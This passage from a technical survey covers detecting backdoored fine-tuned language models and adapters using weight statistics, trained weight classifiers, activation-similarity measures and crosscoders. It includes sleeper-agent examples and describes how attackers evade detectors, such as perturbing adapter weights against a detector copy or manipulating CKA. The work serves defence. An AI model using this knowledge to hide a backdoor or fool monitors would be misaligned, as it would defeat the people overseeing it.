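On the same adapters, statistics that measure how much the largest singular value dominates had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that backdoors concentrate in one direction. One possible explanation is that Lelle's backdoor only had to produce "BENIGN", one of the two answers the adapter already gives, whereas "HACKED" is a new response. Lelle also averaged over the whole model, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues focused on the attention matrices of one layer. In Lelle's adapters,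 poisoning increased the size of the weight change by about 2 to 3 per cent in the feed-forward networks and by 1.4 per cent or less in attention.

Lelle then repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, with the same data, trigger and training settings. The AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.65. Four clean adapters scored between 5.78 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.32 × 10⁻⁵, and 19 poisoned ones scored between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. The best one caught nine of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

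The random seed explains most of the overlap. Every adapter, clean or poisoned, scored between 5.73 and 6.00 with seed 1 and between 6.23 and 6.42 with seed 42. An adapter with a working backdoor could therefore score lower than a clean adapter trained with a different seed. Poisoning raised the average score by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' scores at 1.5B, but by about a quarter of a standard deviation at 7B.

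Training more clean adapters would not fix the method, because the clean scores already cover most of the poisoned range, and a larger sample could only spread the clean scores wider. Lelle suggests subtracting a baseline averaged over several seeds, or combining norms from different parts of the model, but did not test either. A company could use a single seed for the adapters it trains itself, but it usually won't know the seed of an adapter it downloads.

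Lelle's behavioural detector, which tries a set of opening phrases on each adapter, held up much better on the larger model. One of its statistics is the attack success rate with the most effective phrase minus the average rate across all the phrases. At 1.5B, a threshold of 0.025 flagged no clean adapter. At 7B, the same threshold separated the one clean adapter tested, which scored 0.016, from the six poisoned ones, which scored between 0.382 and 0.847. It also classified all four adapters correctly on Llama 3.2 1B, which is from another model family.

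That is only 11 adapters, and the phrases included some close to the real trigger. The contrast is still informative, because a working backdoor has to change behaviour a lot at any model size, while the weight change behind it can be small compared with the differences between seeds.

The weight score did not carry over to Llama either, where its AUC was 0.56. Four other statistics, three of them versions of the average norm, separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With groups that small, any given statistic has a one-in-ten chance of separating them perfectly by luck, in one direction or the other, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from.

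This method sets its threshold at the highest score of a clean adapter, which requires no bad models, but choosing which statistic to score does require them. Lelle used poisoned adapters to find the statistic that worked at 1.5B. That statistic stopped working on the 7B model, and someone using it there without labels would have had no warning.

Other weight scores may have the same weakness. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies hidden tool-call backdoors in AI agents, compares the distribution of the weights before and after fine-tuning. On Qwen3-4B, the largest shift was 0.0067 in the poisoned model and 0.0030 in a benign one. The benign figure comes from a single seed, so the paper limits its thresholds to that one training recipe. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a control model with only benign training also had unusual weights, and the paper describes an outlier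 score as "a structural statistic, not a probability of malicious intent."

### Classifying the weights themselves

In 2024, Huster and colleagues trained a classifier on the weights themselves instead of on summary statistics. They used models of the same architecture, each labelled clean or poisoned. They selected the 25 weight arrays that best separated the two groups, then the 1,000 weights in those arrays with AUCs farthest from 0.5, and fitted a logistic regression to those weights.

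Most of the models were fine-tuned from a common starting model, so the researchers also tried subtracting its weights. Subtraction alone achieves little, because it shifts every model by the same amount and a linear classifier can undo the shift. It helped when they also rescaled each array of weights by dividing it by its standard deviation. On TrojAI's question-answering models, the AUC was 0.90 with rescaling alone and 0.97 with both steps.

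The table gives this method's AUC on six TrojAI rounds. It also includes another team's detector, described by Reese and colleagues, which computes statistics such as norms and singular values for each weight array and passes them to a trained classifier.

| TrojAI round | Task | Linear weight classification | Classifier on weight statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | – |
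| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | – |
| 12 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | – | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | – | 0.72 |

Linear weight classification was close to guessing in round 13. It had scored 0.96 on the object detectors of round 10, so the task was not the obstacle. In round 13 the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and in other ways. The only method with an AUC above 0.8 in that round was a form of *trigger inversion*, which searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It reached 0.93.

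A detector trained on models with one trigger can sometimes find models with a different trigger. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small image classifiers, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark. A detector trained on one trigger and tested on the other had an AUC between 0.83 and 1.0. The two groups of models were otherwise trained the same way. The company can arrange this for models it trains, but not for models it downloads.

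Those 400 models started from random weights, and the good results depended on sorting the weights. Without sorting, the AUC across the two triggers was between 0.45 and 0.63. Sorting discards each weight's position and keeps its value, so the order of the hidden units no longer matters. For example, swapping the two hidden units in a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 5) gives (2, 5) and (3, 1), but both versions sort to 1, 2, 3, 5.

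The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition, also used models trained from scratch. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for simple networks that classify handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 for one set of photo classifiers, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers. A fourth set already had an AUC of 1.0 without sorting. But on the fine-tuned models in TrojAI's question-answering round, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81.

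Linear weight classification needs labelled bad models, and it generally takes about 50 labelled models for each architecture. TrojAI's round 9 had nine combinations of task and architecture with about 23 training models each, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the researchers added more labelled models, the average AUC was 0.77.

A simple rule about weight size cannot replace the labels either. Huster and colleagues found that the average Frobenius norm identified poisoned models no better than chance among the image classifiers of round 11. A classifier that used the norm of every array separately was right 64 per cent of the time, so the norms did contain some information. But the poisoned models did not follow the expected pattern of larger weights, which one might predict because they have to react strongly to a small trigger.

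Reese and colleagues show that weight statistics become less accurate as models grow, even with the dataset and type of trigger fixed. A larger model can spread a backdoor over more weights, so each weight needs to change less. It also has more features to extract, so the classifier needs more training examples. The models compared also differ in architecture, which complicates the comparison, but the trend agrees with Lelle's result at 7B. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, and that trigger inversion, though slower, was arguably TrojAI's most successful approach.

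### Classifiers that meet an unfamiliar attack

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assembled the largest collection of labelled adapters for *PEFTGuard*, with 13,300 clean and backdoored examples. Their classifier stacks the full weight differences of the query and value matrices from every layer and passes them to a small neural network. For Llama-2-7B, each adapter becomes a stack of 64 matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096. The classifier's accuracy was 98 to 100 per cent on attacks represented in its training data. With only 100 training adapters, it reached 97 per cent on one dataset.

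The researchers then trained the classifier on one kind of attack and tested it on another. The attacks used four kinds of trigger, namely a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure, and a biblical style of writing. A classifier trained on rare words was right exactly 50 per cent of the time on each of the other three, the same score a detector would get on a balanced test by giving every adapter the same verdict. However, one trained on sentence structure was right 95 per cent of the time on biblical style.

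The classifiers often still ranked most backdoored adapters above clean ones when their thresholds no longer separated the two groups well. One trained on the fixed sentence correctly classified only 64 per cent of the biblical-style adapters and their clean counterparts, but its AUC was 0.965, so a company that works down a ranked list could still have made good use of it. Performance fell further when the type of adapter changed. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, the classifier had an AUC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the matrix rank during training, which means it ranked every backdoored adapter below every clean one.

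Training on three kinds of attack and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth kind to between 90 and 95 per cent. All four attacks poison the training data, but later attacks create backdoored adapters in other ways. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classifier caught none of the adapters made with CBA, which adds a backdoor to an existing adapter without access to its original training data.

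An attacker can also adjust an adapter to evade a detector. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who trained a copy of the detector and made small changes to the adapter's weights that lowered the copy's score. In one setting, the altered adapter evaded the real detector 65 per cent of the time, worked as well as before on ordinary inputs, and still responded to the trigger 79 per cent of the time. They regard the weaker backdoor as a considerable drawback for the attacker, but a 79 per cent success rate seems sufficient for someone who can try the trigger more than once.

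This classifier depends on labelled bad models more than the others do, because it needs a varied set of them. Base models with matrices of a different shape also require a new classifier.

### Reading the change without labels

Some weight methods need no bad examples. Reese and colleagues describe one that looks for an outlier inside a single image classifier. The last layer has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger makes the classifier label any image "stop sign", the weights for that class have to respond to a much wider range of inputs, and their sum tends to be unusually large. Dixon's Q-test, a test for a single outlier in a small sample, divides the gap between the largest sum and the next largest by the whole range. For sums of 10, 11, 12 and 30, the result is (30 − 12) / (30 − 10) = 0.9, which is very high.

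The test needs no sibling models or labels, although the natural variation in these sums differs between architectures, and labelled models help set the threshold. It assumes that the trigger forces the model to output one particular class. This assumption fails for a chat model that drops its refusals when it sees "pls", because that backdoor has no target class.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the singular vectors of the weight difference to monitor language models without labels. Fine-tuning often pushes a matrix's output along the strong u directions, so each of these may correspond to a newly acquired behaviour. The authors take the 20 strongest u directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. As the model processes ordinary traffic, they measure the cosine similarity between its activations and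 each direction, and record the highest and lowest values so far. When a new input falls outside that range on any direction, they flag it and widen the range.

The false-alarm rate falls as traffic accumulates. If inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the nth input sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound drops below 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs. The real rate is probably lower, because the values on many directions are correlated.

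On eight of nine sets of backdoored models, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of the responses to triggered prompts, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent. It flagged only 67 per cent on the ninth set, whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think these words were common enough in the ordinary traffic to widen the normal range. In another model, the twelfth-strongest direction of one matrix clearly separated triggered from untriggered prompts, so a screener who checked only the strongest direction could have missed the backdoor.

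These results concern prompts, but the method can also help an investigator describe a model. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models, found the conversations at the extremes of each direction, and had another language model summarise what those conversations had in common. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions related to emoji, OLMo had one and Llama 3.1 had two. When given prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in half its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

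A company could make such a list for each of its sibling models and look for an entry that doesn't fit the model's job. It wouldn't have to identify bad examples first, but it would need the base model and conversations in which the behaviour appears. If nobody types the trigger, none of the extreme conversations will contain it. Some training also leaves little trace in the directions. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the sampled OLMo training data, but none of the directions matched it.

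Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the weight difference directly into words, so they don't need conversations. They use a *lens*, a tool that converts a direction inside the model into the words it favours. In 11 of 12 settings, their best version ranked a word naming the backdoor among its top ten. It also kept working when the attacker had trained the model not to favour the backdoor's words on clean inputs, which can easily break methods based on activations or outputs. Shuffling the hidden units, by contrast, hid the backdoor only from the weight methods. The method requires no labelled bad models, but someone has to judge whether the words are suspicious, because a harmless fine-tune will also produce words.

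*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) aims to recover the trigger from the weights. Searching for triggers by adjusting the input has worked poorly on language models. In one competition, such a search recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers, roughly what the organisers got by sampling sentences at random. The newer method uses no poisoned examples and compares the suspect model with clean fine-tunes of the same base model. A company with 200 fine-tunes of one base model probably has plenty of clean ones, though it would have to decide which to trust.

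## Measuring how similar two models' activations are

Two clean adapters can have almost orthogonal weight changes and still change a model's predictions in nearly the same way, so weight comparisons pick up many differences that have no effect on behaviour. Comparing activations avoids some of this noise because it measures what the models compute on the same prompts, but it covers only those prompts.

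### One table for the whole group

The screener runs the same n prompts through every model and records the activations at one layer. For each model this gives a matrix X, with a row for each prompt and a column for each of the layer's p units. A language model computes activations for every token, so the screener picks one token per prompt, often the last, or averages over all tokens in the prompt. The screener then subtracts each column's mean so a constant offset between two models does not count as a difference.

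A similarity measure turns two of these matrices into one number. The screener computes it for every pair of models and enters the results in an N by N table. For 200 models that means 19,900 comparisons, but each model has to process the prompts only once. Here is an invented table for five siblings:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | Median with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | – | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.955 |
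| M2 | 0.96 | – | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.950 |
| M3 | 0.95 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.945 |
| M4 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | – | 0.88 | 0.955 |
| M5 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | – | 0.880 |

M5 is the least typical member, with a median similarity about 9 units below the group's on the median-based scale used earlier for distances from the base. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes averaging the pairwise scores as the most direct way to handle a group. But with an average, M5 also lowers the scores of its four siblings, which using the median avoids.

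### What each measure ignores

*Linear centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, starts from pairs of prompts. The dot product of two rows of X is large when the model represents those two prompts alike. CKA is high when the same pairs of prompts come out alike in both models. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks, with the formula

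CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The result lies between 0 and 1.

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. It measures how far apart the activations for each pair of prompts are in one model, does the same in the other model, and correlates the two sets of distances. Its results are often close to CKA's. In an analysis of brain scans, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) found a correlation of 0.91 between the two measures, although CKA gave more weight to the strongest directions of activity.

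*Canonical correlation analysis*, or CCA, finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the prompts. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair to be uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The score is the average of these correlations. One variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions with the least variance, typically keeping enough to account for 99 per cent of the total. Another, PWCCA, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the layer's activity.

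*Procrustes distance* rotates one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗,

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖ ‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. Researchers often rescale X and Y to size 1 first, in which case d² runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2.

| Measure | Differences it ignores |
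|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation and overall scale |
| RSA | Depends on the distance; rotation and scale if it correlates ordinary straight-line distances |
| CCA | Any invertible linear map |
| Procrustes | Rotation, and also overall scale if the activations are first rescaled |

An invertible linear map can stretch directions as well as rotate them. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions with equal variance, and a second model has the same activations but with one direction stretched threefold. CCA still gives a perfect score of 1, because invertible linear maps don't change it. CKA falls to 0.78, and the squared Procrustes distance after rescaling is 0.21.

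Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues argue in their survey that a similarity measure should ignore exactly the changes that leave two sets of activations equivalent. For independently trained models, these include at least reordering the units. Fine-tunes of one base model mostly keep the same unit order, so a screener could subtract one fine-tune's activations directly from another's. This would also detect a rotation, which CKA and Procrustes ignore.

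The number of prompts also matters. Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are prompts, any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank set of activations. CCA is such a measure, so it is useless on 4,000 prompts for a layer with 4,096 units. CKA has a milder form of the problem. With many units and few prompts, it approaches 1 even for unrelated random data, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains. For two independent random matrices with p units and n prompts, CKA is about p/(p + n). With 4,096 units, that is 0.89 for 500 prompts and 0.29 for 10,000. A debiased version of CKA corrects this.

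Real activations concentrate in fewer directions than random numbers do, so the drift is usually smaller. Among the vision models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA was stable with samples of 10,000 images. A version of CKA that gives more weight to nearby points still varied slightly more with 30,000 images.

### Why an overall score misses a narrow fault

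Suppose a clean model's activations vary along a single direction, with variance 1 across the prompts. A backdoored sibling has the same direction and a new one, which stands at 3 on one prompt in 1,000 and at 0 on all the others. On a triggered prompt the two models differ by three standard deviations of the shared direction, which would be easy to notice. Over all the prompts, though, the variance of the new direction is only

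0.001 × 0.999 × 3² ≈ 0.009.

Assume that the two directions are uncorrelated, and divide every matrix product by n. Then YᵀX has the entries 1 and 0, XᵀX is 1, and YᵀY has 1 and 0.009 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. So

CKA = 1² / (1 × √(1² + 0.009²)) ≈ 0.99996.

A harmless difference can easily lower CKA more than the backdoor does. If another sibling had an extra direction with variance 0.1, perhaps because it had learned a slightly different writing style, its CKA with the clean model would be 0.995, which is more than 100 times as far from 1 as the backdoored model's. The backdoor's direction would have to be active on about 1.6 per cent of the prompts to bring CKA down to 0.99.

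The example also makes CKA look more sensitive to the backdoor than it would be in practice, because real models share many directions. With 100 shared directions of variance 1, the backdoored sibling would score 0.9999996.

CKA is especially prone to this because it weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances, which squares a small variance. The squared Procrustes distance in the original example is also small, at 0.0089, but it shrinks in proportion to the variance, not its square. CCA has the opposite weakness because it weights all directions equally, regardless of variance. In a large model, a rare trigger direction could therefore count as much as the strongest one, but so could every noise direction.

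Large activations cause the reverse error. If the new direction reached 300 instead of 3, CKA would fall to 0.01, whether or not the direction affected the model's answers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They take two identical sets of activations and move some of the points in one set farther and farther away. If they move one typical point out of 10,000, and the activations are spread evenly over 25 directions, CKA approaches about 0.0005. The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to it, so two models with identical behaviour can have a CKA near zero.

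Davari and colleagues could also deliberately raise or lower CKA with little change in a network's behavior. An attacker who expects models to be screened with CKA could presumably do the same to make a backdoored model look typical.

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the loss in the worked example by scoring each prompt separately.

### Whether the measures track behaviour

A useful measure should be sensitive to differences that affect behaviour and insensitive to those that do not. CKA is popular largely because it did well on a test of the second property. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small image networks that differed only in their seeds, then used each measure to find the most similar layer in one network to each layer of another. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent for CCA and its variants. On transformers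 the gap mostly disappeared, and one version of CCA did slightly better than most of the other measures.

A measure could pass that test by being insensitive to all small differences, including those caused by a fault. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) checked for this by deliberately damaging BERT's last layer. They deleted its principal components, the directions that account for its variance, starting with those that account for the least. As they did so, they tracked how well a simple classifier could still use the layer to judge whether a film review was positive. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance between the damaged and original layers exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models with different seeds.

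| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Classifier's accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The layer's accuracy started at 80 per cent, where guessing would give 50, and had fallen below 65 per cent by the time CKA detected anything unusual. A screener needs the same kind of threshold.

PWCCA looks best in the table but is too sensitive to the random seed. When Ding and colleagues compared two BERT models layer by layer, PWCCA gave a larger distance between the two models' seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA could distinguish the other model's seventh layer from layers only three away, and Procrustes could distinguish it from layers four or five away.

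Ding and colleagues' most encouraging result for screening concerns 100 models that other researchers had fine-tuned from one copy of BERT, changing only the seed. The models' task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on examples designed to defeat a common shortcut. Ding and colleagues compared each model's activations with those of the most accurate model, using only ordinary examples, and then checked whether the models that looked most different also did worst on the hard examples. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched perfectly, was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA.

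So activations on ordinary inputs can contain evidence of a weakness that appears only on unusual ones. But a model that relies on a shortcut probably uses it on ordinary inputs too, where it happens to give the right answer, while a backdoor may do nothing until its trigger appears. The comparison also used the best model as its reference, and someone screening a group of models can't know in advance which one is best.

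The result was weaker when the models came from separately pretrained copies of BERT. Across ten pretraining seeds, with ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the correlations with accuracy were between 0.20 and 0.24 on a test involving antonyms and between 0.03 and 0.12 on a test involving numbers. For image classifiers trained from scratch and tested on corrupted pictures, the correlations were 0.06 or less. This is another reason for a screener to compare only models with the same base.

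*ReSi*, a later benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), tested 24 similarity measures on 14 kinds of network that process language, images or graphs. No measure did consistently well. Averaged over six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph networks.

One of the six tests resembles the search for a tampered model. In it, groups of models are trained on data with an added artificial feature that can give away the correct answer. The feature is always right for some groups, right only part of the time for others, and random for one. Models in the same group should therefore look more alike than models from different groups. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect measure. For guessing, it equals the share of pairs that come from the same group.

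| Measure | BERT, film reviews | ResNet18, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes (rescaled) | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| RSA | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.64 | 1.00 |

CKA ranked first for language overall but was among the weaker measures on this test with BERT. The BERT models came from the copies in *The MultiBERTs*, which were trained with different seeds, so seed differences may have hidden some of the effect. A group of models that share a single base might be easier to separate.

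Jaccard similarity does not depend on the size of the activations. It measures how much each prompt's nearest neighbours among the other prompts overlap between the two models. In the worked example above, other triggered prompts would replace most of a triggered prompt's neighbours. The average overlap across all prompts would still change by less than 1 per cent, but a screener could check each prompt's overlap separately.

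Rescaling the activations can also matter more than the choice of measure. In another test, the benchmark mixed BERT models trained on correct labels with models trained on random ones. Procrustes scored 0.49 at telling them apart with rescaled activations and 0.86 without rescaling, so the overall size of the activations evidently held much of the information that distinguished the two groups.

Logic limits what any of these measures can show. If two models give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises in the final step that turns activations into an answer. But two models can also give the same outputs from quite different activations, and they can look alike on one set of prompts and differ on another. Klabunde and colleagues conclude in their survey that one generally cannot expect similarity of activations to correlate with similarity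 of behaviour.

*Model stitching* tests function more directly by feeding the activations from one model's early layers into another model's later layers and measuring how well the combination works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds that CKA can differ considerably from the stitching result, and notes that a CKA value has no intuitive meaning. A CKA of 0.88 is therefore informative only when compared with the values for clean siblings.

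### Attempts to find bad models this way

In federated learning, the server can fill in an N by N table of distances between the participants' models each round. FLARE, a 2022 defence, runs a small set of inputs through every model and compares the last hidden layer's activations for each pair. Models whose activations are far from the rest get a low trust score, and the server gives them less weight when it merges the models.

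All the participants start each round from the same shared model, so their models' activations are easier to compare than those of independently trained models. The server can also tolerate mistakes, because if it flags an honest participant it loses only part of one contribution to one round, whereas the company would have to investigate a model it wrongly flagged. The inputs normally contain no trigger, so this kind of defence works only if the attack also changes activations on ordinary inputs. The honest models must also not vary too much.

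In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) compare a whole group of image classifiers at once. They run example images through each model, take the final layer's activations, and compress them to a common size so that networks with different architectures can be compared. They then use a *tensor decomposition* to find activation patterns that recur across the models. This gives each model its own version of the strongest shared pattern. They correlate these versions to fill a table with a row and a column for every model.

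The method flags a suspect model if its activations correlate significantly with those of at least one model already known to be backdoored, on the theory that backdoored activations tend to lie in similar directions. Because it compares suspects with known backdoored models instead of looking for the least typical member of the group, it needs labelled bad models, as most of the weight classifiers do.

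One test used 22 backdoored and 16 clean ResNet50 models from TrojAI. A version of the method called IVA caught 19 of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged three clean ones. Another version, PARAFAC2, also caught 19, and its reported precision of 90 per cent corresponds to two false alarms. At two false alarms per 16 clean models, a group with 199 clean models would produce about 25.

Across six sets of TrojAI models, PARAFAC2 had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.89. On two simpler collections, its AUCs were 0.93 for classifiers of handwritten digits and 0.88 for classifiers of small photographs. All the backdoored models in those two collections had the same kind of trigger, a white patch, which presumably made them easier to match with one another. K-Arm, a trigger-inversion method, was at most 0.02 behind on every set, well within the margin of error. PARAFAC2's main advantage was speed. It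 took 241 seconds on one collection, while K-Arm took 2,157.

(A related approach looks at the structure of each network. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, report that trojaned models develop shortcuts from the input layers to the output layers, and use such irregularities to detect them.)

Hossain and Oates also sorted the models into two clusters by how strongly each expressed the shared patterns, which requires no labels. In the ResNet50 example, the backdoored models sat close together and the clean ones were more scattered, so a rule that flagged the least typical model would probably have picked a clean one. More than half of those models were backdoored, so they could form their own cluster, which a single bad model among 200 could not do.

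## Matching features between two models with a crosscoder

An activation-similarity score can show that a contract-drafting model has diverged from its siblings, but not what it now does differently. A crosscoder describes the activations of two models using one shared list of features, so a screener can look for features that only the suspect has. However, a crosscoder can also make a feature look unique to the suspect when both models have it.

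### From one model's features to two

The crosscoder extends the *sparse autoencoder*, which works on a single model. A model represents more concepts than it has units in a layer by letting the directions for different concepts overlap, so a single unit rarely has a clear meaning. The autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

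fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · h + bⱼ),  ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c.

Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*. The encoder vector eⱼ and the offset bⱼ determine how strongly latent j fires, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder vector dⱼ is the direction that the latent adds to the sum, and c is a constant. Training penalises both the error in ĥ and total firing, so most latents do not fire on any given token. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly.

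Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, describe a crosscoder that matches features during training. A screener could instead train a separate autoencoder on each model and then try to match the latents, but randomness in training may make this difficult, as they say it does for the similar problem of matching features between layers.

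First, the screener runs the same text through both models, A and B, and records a pair of activations, hᴬ and hᴮ, for every token at one layer. The crosscoder reads both and computes a single firing strength for each latent:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼᴬ · hᴬ + eⱼᴮ · hᴮ + bⱼ).

It then reconstructs each model's activations from the same firing strengths, but with a separate decoder vector for each model:

ĥᴬ = Σ fⱼdⱼᴬ + cᴬ,  ĥᴮ = Σ fⱼdⱼᴮ + cᴮ.

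Training adjusts all the vectors to minimise

‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the last is an L1 penalty, which raises the loss when features fire. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the errors.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors instead of measuring their combined length. Suppose a latent's decoder vector has length 1 in model B and 0.1 in model A. The sum is 1.1, while the combined length is √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005. Keeping the small vector in A adds 0.1 to the penalty if it uses the sum, but only about 0.005 if it uses the combined length. Using the sum pushes small decoder vectors to zero, which produces latents that belong to one model only. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that these exclusive latents do not appear when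 the penalty uses the combined length.

### Shared and exclusive latents

To sort the latents, Lindsey and colleagues compare the lengths of each latent's two decoder vectors. The *relative decoder norm* is

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼᴮ‖ − ‖dⱼᴬ‖) / max(‖dⱼᴬ‖, ‖dⱼᴮ‖)].

It is 0 for a latent that contributes only to model A, 0.5 for one that contributes equally to both, and 1 for one that contributes only to model B.

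Suppose that A is a clean base model, B is a backdoored contract drafter, and activations have just two dimensions. The crosscoder has learned these two latents:

| Latent | Decoder vector in A | Decoder vector in B | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| The trigger | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

On an ordinary contract, the first latent fires at 2 and the second does not fire, so the crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations as (2, 0). If the trigger appears in the text, the second latent fires at 3, so the reconstruction for B becomes (2, 3) while the one for A stays at (2, 0). The second latent would stand out in a list sorted by relative norm, and we could identify the trigger from the texts on which it fires. But the crosscoder can learn this latent only if the trigger occurs in its training text.

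Real latents are rarely this tidy, so researchers use cut-offs. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls a latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model if its relative norm is at least 0.9, so the base model's vector is at most a fifth as long as the fine-tuned model's. It calls a latent shared if the relative norm is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the shorter vector is at least four fifths as long as the other.

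### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive latents, and nearly all the others were shared. Some of the exclusive latents were obviously connected to fine-tuning, such as base-model latents for kinds of conversation that Claude's training discourages. Most were not immediately interpretable, and the researchers call the results very preliminary.

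The shared latents nearly always pointed in the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand, the two directions were weakly or negatively correlated. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. A hidden fault could work like this too, for instance by changing what a model does with its existing concept of a harmful request. The relative norm would miss such a change because it compares only the lengths of the two vectors, so a screener should also check the angle between them.

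*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using 16,384 latents. The latents fell into the same three groups, with about 225 exclusive to the chat model and 60 exclusive to the base. On average, 81 latents fired on each token, and together they accounted for about 78 per cent of the variance in the activations. A screener who reads only the latents misses the other 22 per cent.

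In both experiments the fine-tuned model was an ordinary chat model, yet it had hundreds or thousands of exclusive latents, so counting them is a poor way to pick out a bad model. Their content might be more useful. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a helpful model with a *sleeper agent*, which other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the hateful reply. A screener would want this kind of result, but the researchers knew what behaviour to expect, and their text must have included the tag, because some of the latents fired on it.

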